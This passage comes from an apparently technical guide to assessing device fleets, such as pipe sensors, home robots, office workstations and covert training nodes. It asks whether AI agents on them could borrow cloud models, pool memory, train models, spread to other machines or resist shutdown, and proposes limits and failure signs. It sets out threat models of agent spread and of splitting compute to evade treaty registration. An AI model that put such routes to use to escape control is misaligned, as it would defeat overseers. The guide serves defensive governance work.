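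The size of a licence determines how quickly the fleet stops and how easily it stops by accident. With one day's work per licence, a fleet that its operator can't reach runs for at most about a day after the issuer cuts it off. But if the issuer's servers fail for two days, every device stops, including any in a hospital. Ansari also objects that many countries would refuse to let a foreign authority disable their chips. Approval by several independent governments might make remote shutdown more acceptable, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

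### Matching the limits to the gaps

An assessor who recommends a limit should also name who will enforce it and describe what the enforcer would see if the limit failed.

| Gap | Limit | Who enforces it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet borrows a strong model | short list of destinations, or one metered account | fleet operator and model provider | connections to unlisted addresses, unusual bills, answers too good for the local model |
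| Devices run a large model together | no direct links between devices, or a low bandwidth cap | fleet operator | constant small messages between devices, full memory on devices that should be idle |
| Devices train a model together | cluster counting rule, chip registry, whistleblower rewards, inspections | government | missing chips, unexplained purchases, reports from staff |
| Many weak agents succeed by repeated attempts or teamwork | quotas, fees and limits on attempts | whoever runs the market or the system under attack | bursts of failed attempts, a sudden rise in the team's success rate |
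| Agents take over more machines | segmentation, patches, a different password for each device | network owner and manufacturers | login attempts between segments, unknown machines contacting the fleet |
| Small models outgrow the device limit | expiring licences and repeated tests | licence issuer and assessor | a new small model completes a task that earlier ones failed |
| Nobody can stop the fleet | receive-only link for stop orders, or licences that run out | fleet operator and licence issuer | devices that keep working after a practice shutdown |

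## Four example fleets assessed

The checks give very different results for sensors in the field, robots in people's homes, computers in an office and a secret training network. The table uses real chip specifications for the last three fleets, but the sensor's figures and the size of every fleet are assumptions.

| Fleet | Hardware in each device | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Whole fleet, in H100-equivalents |
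|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sensors | small processor (assumed) | 0.001 trillion | 1 MB | 0.01 |
| 5,000 home robots | Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 259 trillion | 128 GB | about 1,300 |
| 200 workstations | Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 165 trillion | 24 GB | 33 |
| 10 training nodes | 16 Nvidia H100s | 15,840 trillion | 1,280 GB | 160 |

The workstation figures come from CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026). The robot figure is converted from NVIDIA's specification for the T5000, the larger of its two current Jetson Thor modules. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many weights are zero. The full specification implies about an eighth as many ordinary 16-bit operations. A regulator who compared the advertised figure with an H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations would think the robot was twice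 as fast as the data-centre chip, when it is about a quarter as fast.

To check whether a fleet can run a large model, an assessor should use the strongest model that anyone can download. In early December 2026 a good choice is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 GB at four bits each. It uses about 104 billion of them, or 52 GB, for each token. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

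### Sensors without radios

Suppose a water company has 10,000 pressure sensors along its pipes. Each has a 32 GB card for storing readings and a processor that performs a billion operations a second. Technicians visit every sensor twice a year and copy the readings through a cable. The regulator wants to be sure that no sensor can run an agent that writes a page of plans, about 1,000 tokens, in a day.

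Without radios, the sensors can't call an outside model, share a model or compare answers, so most of the checks take only a minute. The sensors' combined speed is about that of one phone, and they can't pool it because nothing connects them.

An assessor could easily overlook the storage card. It has room for a model with 8 billion weights, which the processor could read from the card while running the model. If the card delivers 10 MB a second, each token takes 400 seconds, so a sensor could generate 216 tokens a day. The fleet passes, but not by much. A model with 1 billion weights could generate about 1,700 tokens a day, and such models are improving.

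The cheapest fix is to give each sensor less storage. One 8-byte reading a minute takes up about 2 MB in six months, so a 16 MB chip has ample room for the readings but is far too small for a useful language model. The company should also protect the technicians' laptops, because they are the only machines that connect to every sensor. The laptops should accept only readings in a fixed format, and the sensors should install only updates signed by the manufacturer.

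The verdict would reverse if the company added a radio to each sensor and a single gateway with a mobile internet connection. If every sensor sent 20 bytes every ten minutes, the fleet would produce about 330 bytes a second. A remote model could read all of that over a very slow link and send back instructions, even though the sensors' processors would be no faster than before. This matters most if the devices can also open and close valves. The company could prevent remote control by using a gateway that only sends data out. An outside model could still study the readings but couldn't send instructions, and technicians would have to keep visiting to install updates.

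### Home robots with a cloud model

The 5,000 robots in this example resemble 1X's home robot NEO, which runs large models on a Jetson Thor so that it can respond quickly and depend less on external computers (1X, 2026). The example robots also send difficult planning questions to a frontier model in the cloud. The regulator wants to prevent the robots' agents from breaking into other computers in their owners' homes.

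The fleet fails the first check because the manufacturer designed it to borrow computing power. Closing the cloud account would help but wouldn't be enough, because each robot has ample room for the 27-billion-weight model from Air and colleagues' break-in test, which needs only about 13.5 GB.

The robot's chip is also fast enough. NVIDIA measured 79 tokens a second on a Jetson Thor running a model with 32 billion weights and handling up to eight requests at once. At 214 tokens per step, the median for coding agents in *TraceLab*, the chip could generate about 32,000 steps a day. NVIDIA's *Which Platforms Are Best for Teams* (2026) says that the agent program OpenClaw runs on the module around the clock without a cloud service. It is a marketing page for customers who have to keep all AI work on the device.

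The robots could run an even stronger model together. If each has 110 GB free, thirteen of them can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a 50-millisecond delay between homes, a 1,000-token answer would take at least 14 minutes. The 5,000 robots could run 384 copies at once.

A tighter limit on the chip would not solve the problem for long. NVIDIA plans to sell two smaller modules from early 2027, the T3000 with 32 GB of memory and the T2000 with 16 GB. The T3000 still has plenty of room for the 27-billion-weight model. On the T2000, the robot's own software might leave 8 GB, which is too little today. But if the model size needed for a given ability halves each year, an equally capable model will fit in about nine months. If it falls to a quarter each year, one will fit in four and a half months, when the T2000 may have only just gone on sale.

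Better software can also free up memory. NVIDIA reports that the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them move from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one. On a robot that kept its old module, the same reduction would make room for the 27-billion-weight model.

The easiest fix is to limit which machines the robots can contact. The manufacturer can configure each robot's network hardware to connect only to the manufacturer's own server, which forwards planning questions to the cloud model. The robot then can't contact a laptop in the same home or a robot in another home. Owners would lose some features, such as having the robot turn on a lamp over Wi-Fi. The server would also need strong protection, because an agent that took control of it could reach all 5,000 homes.

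This repair works only if it covers every connection. iFixit lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G among NEO's specifications. If the manufacturer relied on owners' home routers to block connections, a robot could use 5G to bypass the router and Bluetooth to reach devices nearby, and the fleet would fail again.

The robots could also train a model while charging. If they did so for eight hours a night at 30 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the draft treaty allows for a new model. Each would use about one kilowatt-hour a night, which many owners wouldn't notice. Under Epoch AI's rule for the losses from averaging 5,000 copies, the run would be equivalent to very roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a data centre, still about eight times the compute of the Pluralis-8B run. Only the manufacturer, or someone who had taken over its update server,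 could easily organise such a run, so a regulator should ask who can install software on all the robots at once.

### Office workstations with no internet

An engineering company has 200 workstations, each with one 24 GB graphics card, on a fast local network that doesn't connect to the internet. The regulator wants to prevent the company from running a model close to the frontier or training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

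The fleet easily passes the training check. Assuming a cautious 100 trillion FLOP/s per card and 30 per cent utilisation, the cards perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, a twentieth of the limit. Even if every card were an RTX 4090 running nonstop at its full rated speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

It fails the check on running a large model. The cards have 4,800 GB of memory between them, more than three times what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs, but they can hold only two copies if each layer has to stay on one card. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on, lists 93 layers. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number, each layer takes up about 15 GB. A 24 GB card can hold only one layer, so each copy needs 93 cards.

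At half a millisecond each, the chain's 93 messages take about 47 milliseconds per token, and reading the weights takes another 52. A single answer therefore comes out at about ten tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take less than two minutes. By working on many answers at once, the two copies could write up to 3,600 tokens a second in total. Real software would be slower, but even a tenth of that output would be enough for about 145,000 agent steps a day.

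Even if an isolated office can't download the model, somebody could bring it in on a portable drive, since it takes up 1,400 GB. The company should block unknown drives but shouldn't rely on that alone.

The cheapest fix is to set the network switches to block traffic between workstations but still allow access to the file server. Each machine can then run only models that fit on its own card, or run a larger one very slowly by reading it from disk. Workstations could still pass messages of about 14 KB each through the file server, so an administrator could look for a constant stream of small files that other machines read and immediately delete.

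The training verdict changes if the regulator also worries about modifications to existing models, for which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. At the cautious speed, the office would reach that limit in about six months. With an RTX 4090 in every machine, it would take about four months. The company couldn't retrain all of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the usual way, because its cards have room for only about 340 billion weights at 14 bytes each. But many useful open models are smaller than that.

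The office would probably have to register under the treaty, since the draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster even if they never share a job. The draft also covers hardware that owners can repurpose for AI. In one building, 96 RTX 4090s would exceed the speed threshold, and 54 would exceed the memory threshold of 1,280 GB. The draft refers to "accelerator memory", but Rahman recommended counting only high-bandwidth memory, a type found mainly in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so under Rahman's wording only the cards' combined speed would require the office to register.

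### Training nodes at the sixteen-H100 line

The last fleet belongs to an organisation that wants to train a model in secret. It has ten sites connected by ordinary broadband, each with 16 H100s, the most an owner can keep unregistered under the draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Suppose inspectors are likely to discover a secret run within a year. The limit then has to keep any run below 10^24 FLOP for that long.

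One node would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed. The draft's notes assume a more optimistic 50 per cent and give two years, which they call "somewhat impractical". Ten nodes would take about 91 days. If averaging their copies of the model wastes half of that work, the organisation needs six months to match the useful training a data centre could do with 10^24 FLOP. The fleet fails the assessment in both cases, and would cost about $8 million at Rahman's prices.

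The nodes can also run a large model. A single node has 1,280 GB of memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits. Two nodes can hold it, so the ten nodes could run five copies. With 50 milliseconds of latency between its two nodes, each copy could generate up to about nine tokens a second.

Lowering the limit wouldn't help much. The draft's notes suggest it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but the organisation could then spread the same 160 chips over 20 sites. Each site would have room to train a model of about 46 billion weights instead of 91 billion, but the total FLOP would stay the same.

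The draft already forbids this arrangement, but inspectors still have to find the sites. For a single owner, the easiest fix is a registry that totals the owner's chips across all sites. The registry would list 160 H100s for this owner, ten times the threshold, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the sites exchange data.

The organisation could respond by setting up ten companies that each own one node. The registry would then show nothing unusual. Rahman compares this to splitting bank transactions to keep each one below the reporting limit, which money-laundering investigators already know how to detect. They would look for a common source of money behind the purchases.

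Whether a fleet passes the one-year test also depends on the number of nodes. Two nodes would pass because they would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but three would need only ten months and fail. The type of chip matters too. In Rahman's simulation, seven nodes with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each could perform as much computation in two years as was used to train DeepSeek-V3, for $6.3 million. Each of those nodes has 2,304 GB of memory, so its owner would have to register it under the treaty's memory threshold.

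### The assessment sheet

The pass marks below are judgements, not an established standard, and they suit a fleet that could do serious harm. If a fleet misses one, the assessor should ask the operator to fix the shortfall and then repeat that check.

| Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| What must the fleet be unable to do? | One sentence states the task, the deadline and the scale. |
| Can any device get help from a larger computer? | Test calls to a commercial model, a rented server and an unlisted address fail over every radio and port. If the operator allows one metered account, its spending cap buys too few steps for the task. |
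| How many FLOP could the fleet perform by the deadline? | The total is less than the training job needs, even at full rated speed day and night. If so, skip the question on training. |
| Could devices that can reach one another run a model strong enough for the task? | They have too little memory and storage for it, or they could write less than a tenth of the necessary tokens by the deadline. |
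| Could the fleet train such a model, or adapt an existing one? | After likely losses, it could do less than a tenth of the necessary computing for either. |
| Could many small agents do the task together? | A full team fails in an isolated trial, and the agents have no automatic way to recognise success. |
| Could the agents take over more machines? | They can't reach any machine that runs a stronger model or controls something dangerous. The weekly growth rate, c × f × s, is less than half the share of infected machines that owners clean up each week. |
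| Does the limit on each device hold? | A specialist with administrator control can't exceed it on a sample that includes the oldest devices. |
| When will a capable enough model fit on one device? | The estimated date is later than the next test, and the assessor repeats the tests at least every six months. |
| Can the operator stop the fleet? | In a practice shutdown, every device stops within the agreed time. |
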